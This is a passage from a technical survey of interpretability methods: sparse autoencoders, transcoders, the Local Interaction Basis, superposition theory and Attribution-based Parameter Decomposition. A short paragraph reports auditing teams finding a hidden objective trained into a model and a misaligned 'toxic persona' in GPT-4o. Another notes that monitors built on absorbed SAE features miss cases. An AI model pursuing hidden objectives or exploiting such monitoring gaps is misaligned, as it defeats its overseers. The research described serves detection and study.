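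In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) kept the SAE fixed and adjusted the language model around it. They added the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, and trained only these additions to reduce the KL divergence from the original model's output. Training on 15 million tokens removed 30–55% of the extra loss caused by SAEs in Google's Gemma 2 models. In Gemma-2-2B, their method reached a loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. But in Llama-3.2-1B, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss, 2.67 against 2.70. The method also changes the model that researchers want to understand.

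Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, adjusted the SAE instead. He trained it on squared error until the last 25 million tokens, then on a combination of squared error and KL divergence. The two can differ in size by a factor of 50 to 1,000, so he rescaled the KL divergence at every step to match the squared error. This removed 20–50% of the extra loss.

He compared this with SAEs that used the combined loss for all 500 million tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, the short correction did as well or better when 40, 80 or 160 elements were active, and worse with 20. It took about half the time. The saving can exceed 90% in other settings, because local training can stop running the language model at the SAE's layer and reuse stored activations to train many SAEs.

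Karvonen achieved more than half of the improvement with a very restricted adjustment to the SAE's weights, the product of matrices only two columns wide. This also bears on Apollo's argument, because it suggests that much of the harm local SAEs do to the output comes from a simple error rather than from learning the wrong features.

The SAEs trained with the combined loss throughout seem to have learned different features, but not clearly better ones. They scored lower than the others on several tests in SAEBench, a set of practical benchmarks. One test measures whether changing a few elements can alter one fact about a city, such as its location, without altering others, such as its language. Karvonen suspected that the training data might be the cause, since end-to-end training has to process neighbouring tokens together rather than in shuffled order. He also said that these SAEs might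 be more faithful to the model but harder to interpret with current tests. The scores may not apply to Apollo's SAEs, because his combined loss penalises errors at the SAE's own layer and neither of Apollo's new losses does.

A more recent method, presented in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026), trains only the final layer's sparse features to reproduce the model's output. It then works backwards, training each earlier layer's features to predict which features will be active in the next layer, and how strongly. This takes about 1.5 times as long as training ordinary SAEs, and well under half as long as end-to-end training. In eight language models, features in neighbouring layers corresponded more closely than with seven other methods, including end-to-end SAEs. Kaneko and colleagues caution that the training partly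 guarantees this result, and they treat their experiments on steering and on removing features as the main independent evidence.

### What changed from the 2022 assumptions

Apollo's team replaced the fourth of the five assumptions, that researchers should judge a dictionary by how well it reproduces activations with few elements. The team instead judged it by how well it preserves the model's output and, in the downstream version, the activations of later layers too. This also weakened the fifth assumption, that researchers can study each layer by itself, because training now depended on what later layers do with an activation. But each SAE still described a single layer, and its loss did not account for how earlier layers had produced the activation.

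The other three assumptions stayed as they were in 2022. Features were still directions, the L1 penalty still favoured descriptions that used few features, and the aim was still to find the features that the network uses. But Braun and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that a network has a definite set of features. If activations consisted of a small, fixed set of true features, they wrote, local SAEs would find them, and the choice of loss wouldn't matter. They took feature splitting as a sign that this doesn't happen in practice.

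## Why Apollo turned from activations to parameters

End-to-end training changed what a sparse autoencoder had to preserve, but it still produced a list of directions in a network's activations. By January 2025, researchers at Apollo doubted that such lists would lead them to a network's mechanisms, the parts of its learned computation that it uses on some inputs but not others. They gave their reasons in three publications that month: the survey by Sharkey and colleagues, the paper in which Braun and colleagues introduced parameter decomposition, and a post by Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025).

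Chughtai and Bushnaq distinguish features of the activations, which help explain the statistical pattern of the vectors at one layer, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. Suppose every input to a model is a pair of numbers that lies on a complicated curve, but the model treats the two numbers as unrelated. The activations would still trace the curve, and an SAE could learn it in detail, even though the curve plays no part in what the model does. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that any method that studies one layer in isolation is likely to find features of the activations.

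### Splitting, combining and absorption

Larger dictionaries split features, as Anthropic's did when one base64 feature became three. If the splitting stopped at some size, the dictionary of that size would be a natural candidate for the true set of features. Braun and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bart Bussmann and others as evidence that SAEs do not settle on any such set.

Splitting matters most to someone who wants to describe how one layer computes the next. If a layer multiplies a ten-dimensional vector by a 10-by-10 matrix, the matrix's 100 entries describe the layer completely. But if a researcher trains a 1,000-element dictionary on each side of the layer, there are up to a million connections between their elements. Larger dictionaries would have even more, although the layer has not changed. Ordinary SAE training does not encourage these connections to be sparse.

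An SAE can also combine features that the model treats separately. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with one dictionary element for each colour and each shape would have two elements active on every input, while an SAE with one element for each of the four combinations would have only one, so training for sparsity favours the combinations.

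Sparsity can also favour separate elements over combinations. If three properties of one type and three of another are active together, separate elements need six active units and combinations need nine. In both cases the SAE learns the sparser description, but the model may use the other one because it suits a later computation. The activations of a single layer don't show which description the model uses.

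Several readers thought this objection was weak. One argued that a researcher can add up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" to get the effect of "red", and that knowing which human concepts a model represents would be valuable even without knowing exactly how it divides them. The authors answered that one could say the same about neurons, which represent the activations with no error. They wrote that using the model's later computations to work out its features is "the whole job of a decomposition". They agreed that their examples did not prove the approach hopeless, which is why the title includes "may be".

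Absorption is a related fault in which a general element fails to activate because a more specific element already includes its direction. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" along perpendicular directions, and the activation for "short" contains both. One element halfway between them has a lower L1 penalty than two separate elements, as in the earlier example. An SAE may therefore use that one element for "short" and keep a "starts with S" element for words such as "snake" and "sand". The "starts with S" element then looks like a detector for all words that start with S, but it doesn't respond to "short".

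David Chanin and colleagues found gaps of this kind in 2024 when they examined SAE elements for the first letters of words. Anyone who used such an element to monitor a model would miss some cases, and couldn't tell this from the examples that activate the element most.

Researchers have since reduced absorption by training SAEs differently. In 2025, Bussmann and others introduced Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once, each of which must reconstruct the activations by itself. The smallest dictionary is too small to include an element for "short", so its element for the letter S has to cover that word too. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct the activations slightly less accurately than ordinary SAEs.

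Even if an SAE does not find the model's exact features, researchers can test whether it works as well as a dictionary built by hand. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, using GPT-2 small and indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Cunningham and colleagues had used. They built a direction for each name by taking the average activation on sentences with that name and subtracting the overall average. They used these directions to change which name the model was representing, and compared the results with edits made using SAEs.

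Makelov and colleagues found that the newer gated and TopK SAEs did about as well as the handmade directions when trained on sentences from the task. This is good evidence that a dictionary can be useful without being the true one, although it comes from a single, well-understood task. They also saw SAEs split what looked like one concept into many elements.

### Features with several dimensions

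The 2022 work assumed that each feature is a single direction. The strong form of this assumption is that directions with specific functions are enough to describe any mechanism usefully. According to a comment on the post *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a mechanism that is hard to describe this way would be evidence against the strong form.

GPT-2 small's representation of a token's position in the text may be an example. Apollo's team found that position explained about 97% of the variation along the four most important directions in the middle of the model. The first direction marked the start of the text, values along the second grew steadily with position, and values along the third and fourth rose and fell in waves. Together, these form a helix. An SAE can approximate the helix with many elements that each cover a short stretch, and Chughtai and Bushnaq report that SAEs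 trained at the start of GPT-2 do this. These elements are sparse, even though position is a smooth quantity present on every token.

Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Seven dictionary elements could represent the seven days, but a list of them would not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. A model could use this order to work out which day comes two days after Monday by rotating the circle two sevenths of a turn.

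The arrangement of SAE elements, called feature geometry, can carry information too. Braun and colleagues give the example of an element for Einstein, whose direction was similar to those of elements for physics, Germany and famous people. They suggest that the element points partly towards physics because the network applies its physics mechanisms to anything in that direction. If so, the geometry reflects the network's computation, and a dictionary that treats each element as an independent unit does not explain it.

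Dictionaries may still be a good first step towards understanding geometry, since researchers noticed the pattern around Einstein by studying an SAE. But Chughtai and Bushnaq see a circular problem in this. Researchers need to understand the geometry to choose the right kind of decomposition, but they usually plan to understand it by first decomposing the activations well.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

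If SAEs find features of the activations, they should find some even in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a revised version of *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each model:

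1. the ordinary trained model;
2. the same model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original matrix;
3. a version that kept the trained vectors for tokens but had random weights elsewhere;
4. the model as it was before any training;
5. a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

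To score an element, the team had a language model describe what the element responded to. The same language model then read texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for the trained and randomised models.

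A likely reason is that text is already sparse, since any given word appears rarely. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find the word again. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random networks may make their inputs sparser, but they don't settle on a cause.

The result shows that an average interpretability score is not evidence of learned structure, though SAEs may still find some. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each SAE element's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, while in random models most elements stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

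The gap in scores was also larger in small models, which fits Anthropic's earlier success in distinguishing a trained one-layer model from a random one. Another group studied models that play chess, where useful concepts need not be rare, and found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Some computations span several layers or attention heads. In Anthropic's small transformers, a single pattern was spread over several heads, and other work suggests that a model can build up one representation over several layers. An SAE placed partway through those layers would then receive an unfinished representation. Braun and colleagues object that researchers have to adapt dictionary learning separately to each of these cases, and that it isn't clear how.

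The most developed answer is the transcoder. Unlike an SAE, it takes an MLP's input and reproduces the MLP's output, again with few active units. Its elements therefore stand in for the MLP's computation, and a researcher can see which earlier elements feed into each one. In a cross-layer transcoder, an element can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs, so one element can represent a computation that spans layers.

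In 2025 Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how active elements lead to a particular output. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed elements for Dallas activating elements for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas elements with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is causal evidence for the graph's account. Apollo's researchers wanted this kind of step-by-step explanation. However, Anthropic found its graphs satisfying on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and each graph explains a single prompt.

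Chughtai and Bushnaq thought transcoders were a step in the right direction because they take in more information about how the model computes. But they agreed with a reader who pointed out that transcoders can still learn patterns that the model doesn't use. For example, if an MLP only rotates its input and the data lie on a curve, a transcoder will divide the curve into segments before and after the rotation, even though the MLP doesn't use those segments.

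Both kinds of dictionary also leave errors. Sharkey and colleagues report that when OpenAI researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million elements into GPT-4, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about 10% of the computing power. End-to-end training and the short corrections developed later recover part of such losses, but the dictionaries don't explain any computation that remains in the error.

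Dictionaries have proved useful despite these faults. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams tried to find a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Three succeeded, and SAEs were among the tools they used. The same year, OpenAI researchers studied why training GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad advice made it behave badly in general. They found an SAE element for a "toxic persona" that helped control the behaviour.

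Google DeepMind's interpretability team had less success with SAEs. When it tried to detect harmful requests, simple linear classifiers trained directly on the activations did better than ones that used SAE elements. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. These results are reasonably consistent, because SAEs help researchers discover concepts they had not thought to look for but are less useful when researchers already know the concept and have labelled examples.

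### The Local Interaction Basis

Apollo's researchers had already tried to keep activations and choose better directions in them. The problem they faced is clearest in another of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples. Ten neurons receive a number *x*, and the next layer combines their activations *a*₁ to *a*₁₀ into a weighted sum that approximates *x*²:

*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*a*₁₀

The only direction in this ten-dimensional space that matters to the model is (*w*₁, …, *w*₁₀), which gives *x*². The nine directions perpendicular to it are by-products of computing *x*², but nothing in the activations shows which direction matters. The gradient of the output does, because it is (*w*₁, …, *w*₁₀) for every input. In this small case a researcher could read the direction from the weights, but that would be much harder in a layer that computed 80,000 such functions with 40,000 neurons.

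In May 2024 the team published a method that combined activations with gradients. They based it on the parameters, particularly on changes to them that don't affect what the network computes. The forum post *The Local Interaction Basis* argued that because training lowers the loss, how the loss depends on the parameters must determine which features a network learns.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) described three ways to change a network's weights with little or no effect on its output. First, suppose two neurons always have the same activation *a*. A neuron in the next layer receives *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*a*, so raising *w*₁ by 1 and lowering *w*₂ by 1 has no effect. This works separately for each neuron in the next layer. Second, when some combination of a layer's outputs has little or no effect on later layers,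 the weights that produce it can change with little or no effect too. Third, when ReLU neurons always switch on and off together, they act as one linear step, and many pairs of weight matrices would give the same result.

The first two follow from the formula for how an output *f* changes with the weight from neuron *j* to neuron *i*:

∂*f*/∂*W*ᵢⱼ = (∂*f*/∂*p*ᵢ) · *a*ⱼ

Here *a*ⱼ is the activation of neuron *j*, and *p*ᵢ is the total input to neuron *i*. If the activations are dependent on each other, or the gradients are, then some of these products are dependent too. Moving the parameters in certain directions then has no effect on the output, at least for small changes.

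To count the parameters that do matter, the team borrowed a quantity from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how such free directions affect learning. If *V*(*ε*) is the volume of parameter settings whose loss is below *ε*, the effective number of parameters is

*N*_eff = 2*ε* · d(log *V*)/d*ε*

For one parameter *w* with loss *w*², the loss is below *ε* when *w* is between −√*ε* and √*ε*, so *V* is 2√*ε* and *N*_eff is 1. A parameter that never affects the loss adds nothing to *N*_eff. One with loss *w*⁴ counts as half a parameter, because it can move further before the loss rises noticeably. The team measured the loss by how far the network's outputs moved from their original values, so that two different functions that performed equally well would not count as the same.

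The theory predicts that training favours solutions with fewer effective parameters and that these solutions generalise better. The Apollo team hoped that a description without the free directions would also be easier to understand. The team proved that some kinds of freedom allow a description in which fewer pairs of directions in neighbouring layers interact.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned part of this theory into a method that works backwards from the last layer:

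1. Find the principal components of a layer's activations. Drop those along which the activations hardly vary, and rescale the rest to vary equally.
2. For every input, calculate how much each feature in the next layer would change if the activation moved slightly along each remaining direction.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition to all these gradients together, and use the resulting directions as the layer's features.
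4. Drop the features that hardly affect the next layer, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

The earlier example had a large direction that doesn't affect the network's output and a small one that determines it. Principal component analysis would rank the large direction first. The Local Interaction Basis would drop the large direction in the last step because its gradient is zero.

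The method deliberately departs from superposition by assuming that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Neurons could be hard to interpret because a layer has more features than dimensions, or because its features are few enough to fit but don't line up with individual neurons. The team tested the second explanation because it was simpler.

### What it found in toy models and language models

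The first test was a one-layer transformer that added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 113. Networks usually solve this task with waves of a few frequencies, which makes their features easy to recognise. Across five trained models, the team found about 14 irrelevant features in the middle layer with principal component analysis and only 3 with the new method. But in four of the five models, the team found as many leading features that mostly followed a single wave with the new method as with principal component analysis, or slightly fewer.

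The second test used small image classifiers with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove all but about 25 interactions between each pair of layers with almost no loss of accuracy, and the new method always needed fewer interactions than principal component analysis. It also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. When the team set this direction to the average value for an image's true category, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This confirms that the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles, although some improvement is unsurprising because the change gives the network part of the answer.

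In GPT-2 small, the method brought little benefit. Apart from the positional features, most directions had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither description fit the texts that activated it moderately. With both methods, the team could remove 80–95% of the interactions in a layer before the model's loss rose by 0.1. The new method usually let the team remove slightly more across MLPs, but the team wrote that even an improvement from 80% to 90% would not be enough for its purposes. The team also found no separate modules in the graph of interactions.

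Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that language models have more features than dimensions, contrary to their central assumption. They added that SAE features seemed easier to interpret than their own. Their method's failure is indirect evidence for superposition, although the method could also have failed because it chose the wrong directions within the available dimensions.

The team hoped to extend the method to dictionaries with more elements than dimensions. Lucy Farnik and colleagues published a similar method in 2025, the Jacobian SAE, which trains dictionaries on both sides of an MLP and penalises the interactions between them. They found sparser interactions in trained language models than in randomised ones, whereas ordinary interpretability scores often fail to distinguish the two. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) gives theoretical support for this approach by proving that sparse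 dependencies can identify features even when activations are not simple sums of directions, as ordinary SAEs assume they are.

### Computing in superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* showed how a network can store many features in a few dimensions and read them out again, but a real network also has to compute with them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Kaarel Hänni, Jake Mendel and colleagues showed how a network could compute logical operations such as AND on features stored this way. Their construction lets a network *D* neurons wide emulate a logical circuit about *D*^1.5 wide, as long as few parts of the circuit are active at once.

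*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extended the idea from logic gates to whole small networks. Suppose we want to fit many small networks into a large one that has too few neurons to give each small network its own. The construction copies each neuron of a small network onto several neurons of the large one and averages the copies to read its value. Different small networks share some of the large network's neurons, so they can disturb each other's copies. If a neuron has ten copies and another network disturbs one of them, the average moves by only a tenth of the disturbance. This works if only a few of the small networks are in use on any one input.

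Their first calculation was wrong, because errors grew too quickly from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) corrected it. If at most *z* small networks are active at a time, the number that fit is roughly

*T* ≈ *D*² / (*z*²*d*²)

A network can store at most roughly e^(*D*/8*zd*)/*d* *d*-dimensional features if it doesn't compute on them. With *d* and *z* both 10, a network 10,000 neurons wide could run about 10,000 small networks or store about 27,000 features, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Doubling its width would raise these limits to about 40,000 small networks and over seven billion features.

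Computation is much more limited than storage because the weights of unused circuits are always present in the large network. These weights can pick up stray signals from active circuits and pass them on as noise, whereas a stored feature that is absent adds nothing to the activation. The problem first appears in the second layer, so experiments with a single layer will miss it.

The number of neurons in a network is proportional to its width, but the number of weights grows with the square of the width, as *T* does. The small networks together therefore cannot have more parameters than the large one. Bushnaq and Mendel describe this as a lack of superposition in parameter space, meaning that a network cannot have more separate operations than parameters, even though a layer can have more features than dimensions.

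The construction also showed that several assumptions behind SAEs were unnecessary. A small network inside the large one can use several dimensions at once and spread its computation over different layers, and its representation doesn't have to be sparse. Most importantly for what came next, the large network's parameters are a sum of vectors, one for each small network. Bushnaq and Mendel suggested that if real networks have the same property, it might be possible to recover the small networks from the sum, and mentioned that Apollo was already trying.

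These constructions show that a network could compute this way, but not that training would produce such a network. Bushnaq and Mendel warned that real data may not be sparse in the right way to make networks learn such circuits. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that the constructions generally rely on most weights being zero or negligible. The small network it examines was trained to compute the AND of pairs of inputs and learned a dense solution instead.

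*Rotations in superposition* (2025) tested the corrected theory on a network with hand-set weights that rotated many two-dimensional inputs. The theory worked when *T*(*d*/*D*)² was below 0.004, where *T* is the number of small networks, *d* is the width of each, and *D* is the width of the large network that holds them. At that limit, the large network has to be over 250 times as wide as a small one to hold more small networks than it could by giving each its own neurons. The author's laptop could not run networks large enough for much superposition.

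### Looking for mechanisms in the parameters

Braun and colleagues treated a network's parameters as a sum of parts. If a method has to find parts that add up exactly to the original parameters, it can't gain sparsity by adding finer and finer parts, as an SAE can by adding dictionary elements. They compared how a transcoder and a parameter method would describe a layer that applies one linear map to all its inputs. The transcoder could keep dividing the inputs into narrower groups, with an element for each, while the parameter method should find a single part, the map itself. This was a thought experiment, so it didn't show whether a trained method would behave this way.

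The same approach suggested a new definition of a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat" would be a feature if the network had a mechanism for cats, but "cat or car" would be one only if the network had a mechanism for that combination. The property doesn't have to be one-dimensional or understandable to humans. A mechanism can also span several layers or attention heads, because the vector describing it has an entry for every parameter in the network.

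Activations still had one clear advantage, since there are far fewer of them than parameters. A reader of Chughtai and Bushnaq's post raised a more basic difficulty, arguing that someone who doesn't know what A and B are can't judge the safety of weights that separate them, and that the same weights could be safe on one set of inputs and dangerous on another. However, Apollo's new method used the network's behaviour on real inputs to decide where to split the parameters.

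## Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) splits a network's weights into a sum of parts and trains those parts so that the network needs only a few of them for each input. Braun and colleagues tested it on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. Sharkey had proposed looking for sparsely used directions in a network's parameters, and Bushnaq, with help from Mendel, developed the method for measuring which of them the network uses on a given input.

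### A mechanism as a vector of parameters

We can write out all of a network's weight matrices as one long list of numbers, which is a vector in parameter space. A network with 100,000 weights is then a single point in a space of 100,000 dimensions. APD describes this vector **θ** as a sum of parameter components:

**θ** = **P**₁ + **P**₂ + … + **P**_C

Each component is a vector with an entry for every weight in the network, and ideally each is one mechanism. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over many neurons and layers, which still form a single vector. Changing the weights along this vector changes the output when the network uses the fact, but removing the vector should leave the output the same when the network doesn't use it.

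Training stores everything a network learns in its parameters, which makes them a natural place to look for mechanisms. Braun and colleagues also gave four more specific reasons for choosing parameter space:

1. A mechanism should do part of what the network does. Parameter space contains the whole network, a zero vector that does nothing, and everything in between.
2. Mechanisms may not line up with single neurons, attention heads or layers. A vector in parameter space can cover any mixture of these.
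3. Networks seem to compute with features in superposition. Several vectors can use the same neurons, so a network can have more mechanisms than neurons.
4. Some features have several dimensions, such as the circle for days of the week. A component can act on all of them together.

These reasons show that parameter space has room for mechanisms, but not that the mechanisms of real networks combine by addition in that space. Braun and colleagues call the assumption that they do "parameter linearity", and say that only experiments can settle whether it holds beyond toy networks. Bushnaq and Mendel's constructions satisfy it approximately.

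The components must do more than sum to the network's original weights. Suppose a network has a single weight and multiplies its input by 3. The components 3, 3 and −3 have the right sum, and the first alone gives the right output on every input, so the decomposition seems exact and sparse. But the other two components only seem inactive because they cancel each other out. If we remove only the −3, the network multiplies its input by 6.

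Braun and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition, under which components are inactive only if removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. Checking every combination would take far too long, so APD only estimates whether a decomposition meets this condition.

### How training works

The components start out random. Each training step then has four parts:

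1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and record its outputs.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the outputs on each input.
3. Select the components with the largest estimates, add them up, and run the network with the sum as its weights.
4. Adjust the components to reduce three losses, which measure whether all the components add up to the original weights, whether the selected ones reproduce the original output, and whether the selected ones are simple.

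The estimate in the second part is the component's attribution:

*A*_c(**x**) = √[ (1/*d*) Σₒ ( Σᵢ (∂*f*ₒ/∂*θ*ᵢ) *P*_c,ᵢ )² ]

Here *f*ₒ is one of the network's *d* outputs, *θ*ᵢ is a weight, and *P*_c,ᵢ is component *c*'s entry for that weight. The inner sum estimates how much the output would change if we removed the component, assuming the output changes linearly with the weights.

Suppose a network computes 2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂, so its weights are (2, 3), and APD has two components, currently (1.2, 0.5) and (0.8, 2.5), and selects one per input. On the input (1, 0), the gradient is (1, 0), so the attributions are 1.2 and 0.8. APD selects the first component, which gives an output of 1.2 instead of 2. Training raises the 1.2 towards 2 and, because the components have to add up to the original weights, lowers the 0.8 towards 0. On the input (0, 1), APD selects the second component, and training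 raises the 2.5 towards 3 and lowers the 0.5 towards 0. The components end up near (2, 0) and (0, 3).

APD fixes the average number of selected components over a batch, not the number for each input. An input that needs several mechanisms can therefore use more than one that needs none. The three losses are:

| Loss | Formula | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Σᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − Σ_c *P*_c,ᵢ)² | All components add up to the original weights |
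| Minimality | Difference between the original output and the output of the selected components | A few components are enough on each input |
| Simplicity | Σ *λ*ᵖ over the singular values *λ* of the selected components | Each selected component has low rank |

The simplicity loss is necessary because a single component containing the whole network would satisfy the other two losses perfectly. It would equal the network's parameters, and the network would never need more than one component.

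The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it reads from. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction, so it is the simplest nonzero matrix. Because rank changes in whole steps, APD instead penalises the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power *p* of 1 or less. For example, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has the same sum of squared singular values as one with 1.41 and 0. With *p* = 0.9, which Braun and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the penalties are 2 and 1.37, so the rank-one matrix has the lower penalty.

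In some experiments they also trained the selected components to reproduce some of the network's hidden activations, for the same reason as with Apollo's downstream autoencoders. It is unclear how closely the hidden activations should match, because in theory unused mechanisms add noise that the network later filters out. APD does not decompose the biases and treats them as a component that is always active.

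### The link to minimum description length

Braun and colleagues derived these losses from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down. Here, the task is to describe which components the network used on an input. With *C* components in total, it takes log₂ *C* bits to name an active one. Describing its activity takes another *α* bits for each unit of rank, so the total for one input is

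Σ over active components of (log₂ *C* + *α* × rank)

where the rank of a component is the sum of the ranks of all its weight matrices. The first part of the formula grows with the number of active components and leads to the minimality loss. The second part grows with their rank and leads to the simplicity loss.

The formula also determines when two rank-one pieces should count as one mechanism. Suppose *α* is 8 and there are 128 components, so naming one takes 7 bits. If the network uses both pieces on an input, describing them separately takes 2 × (7 + 8) = 30 bits, while describing them as one rank-two component takes 7 + 2 × 8 = 23 bits. If the network uses only one piece, the separate description takes 15 bits and the joint one still takes 23. Joining them saves bits if both are active on more than 8/15 (about 53%) of the inputs that use either.

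The threshold rises with *α*. If *α* is very large, every component has rank one. If *α* is zero, all the components merge back into the original network. So *α* sets how finely APD divides a network, but the principle doesn't determine the value of *α*.

APD's result also depends on the inputs. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked whether APD would treat a car's steering wheel and speedometer as one mechanism, since both are active whenever someone drives. Sharkey agreed that telling mechanisms apart requires inputs that use one without the other. A car's engine and brakes are easier to separate, because one can remove the brakes without consequence whenever the driver isn't braking.

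A reader of Apollo Research's announcement found a gap in the derivation. APD calculates one attribution for each component, whatever its rank, so it isn't clear why a component of rank two should need 2*α* bits instead of *α*. If it needs only *α*, the argument justifies the minimality loss but not the simplicity loss. According to the reply, the description was meant to include a separate attribution for each rank-one piece, but this is unsatisfying because nothing in the method needs the separate numbers. The simplicity loss is still a reasonable choice, but the derivation supports it less well than the minimality loss.

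Sharkey was also unsure whether a network has one true decomposition. He suggested that even for a network designed by hand, the designer's account may be only the shortest of several correct ones.

### The toy model of superposition, worked through

The first test used the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W***x** + **b**). With five features and two hidden dimensions, the columns of *W* can form a regular pentagon. If each column has length 1, the matrix is:

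| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden entry | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second hidden entry | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

Braun and colleagues took the network's true mechanisms to be five matrices, each with one column of *W* and zeros everywhere else. These matrices have rank one and add up to *W*.

Suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 1. The hidden activation is (1, 0), and multiplying it by *W*ᵀ gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. With a bias of −0.31, the ReLU leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and 0 for the others. If we keep only the first column of *W*, the values before the bias are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the final output is the same. The other four columns contribute only interference, which the bias and ReLU remove.

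In the experiment, each feature was present on 5% of inputs, so about 90% of the inputs with any features had exactly one. By the earlier bit counts, an input with one feature takes 15 bits to describe if each component is a single column. It would take 23 bits if one component contained the whole matrix, and usually 30 if the components were the two pieces of a singular value decomposition, because most features need both. The whole matrix takes fewer bits than single columns when two or more features are present, but this is rare. Averaged over the inputs with any features, single columns take about 17 bits.

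This example also shows how features that overlap in the hidden layer can have mechanisms that don't overlap in parameter space. In the hidden layer, five directions share two dimensions. But *W* has ten entries, and each mechanism uses two that no other mechanism uses, so the five mechanisms are at right angles to one another.

APD found these mechanisms. Braun and colleagues compared the columns of *W* with the corresponding columns of the components using mean max cosine similarity, the score Conjecture used in 2022. It was 0.998 for the network with five features and 0.996 for a larger one with 40 features in 10 dimensions. However, the components' columns were too short, averaging 89% and 94% of the original length. Braun and colleagues suspected that the components were also learning small amounts of one another's mechanisms to reproduce the interference in the original output.

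The smaller network was harder to decompose. APD worked on it only after the team calculated the attributions from the components instead of the original network, a change that didn't help elsewhere. Sharkey suggested on AXRP that vectors in two dimensions interfere with each other during training.

### From components back to features

Each rank-one component identifies directions in activation space as well as a mechanism. The component for feature 1 writes that feature from the input to the direction (1, 0) in the hidden layer. The five components give five directions in the two-dimensional hidden space, which form the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder would have to find. APD found this dictionary without training on the hidden activations. Goodfire later described this as a direct translation from parameters into activation space.

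A component generally reads from directions along which the activations vary and writes to directions that affect the output. It should therefore ignore a direction that has large activations but no effect on the output, whereas an ordinary autoencoder would reproduce it. A higher-rank component reads from several directions and so can describe a multidimensional feature.

Like dictionary learning, APD looks for a description in which only a few parts are active on each input. Its selection rule comes from TopK autoencoders. An earlier version instead penalised the attributions directly, much as the L1 penalty does for an autoencoder's coefficients, but it worked less well for reasons the team didn't understand. The idea of training on the network's output comes from end-to-end autoencoders. APD also shares some problems with dictionary learning, since components can die during training and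 the surviving ones can be too small.

A parameter component is active when it affects the output, even if it isn't tied to any sparse property of the input. A mechanism the network uses on every input can therefore be a single component that is always active. By contrast, an autoencoder or transcoder element is active when its value passes a threshold, which also filters out interference from overlapping features.

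### More functions than neurons

A harder test is compressed computation, Braun and colleagues' term for when a network seems to compute more functions than it has neurons. Their network had 100 inputs, each zero 99% of the time and otherwise between −1 and 1. For each input *x*ᵢ, it had to output *x*ᵢ + ReLU(*x*ᵢ). A fixed random matrix mapped the inputs into a residual stream with 1,000 entries, an MLP with only 50 neurons added its output to the stream, and the transpose of the random matrix mapped the result to 100 outputs. The stream already carried the *x*ᵢ terms, so the MLP had to supply the 100 ReLUs.

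The trained network used its 50 neurons to handle all 100 inputs about equally. Each input relied on several neurons, which it shared with other inputs. The outputs were too small, with an input of 1 giving about 1.6 instead of 2, but the error was still lower than that of an obvious solution, which is to give one neuron each to 50 of the inputs and ignore the rest.

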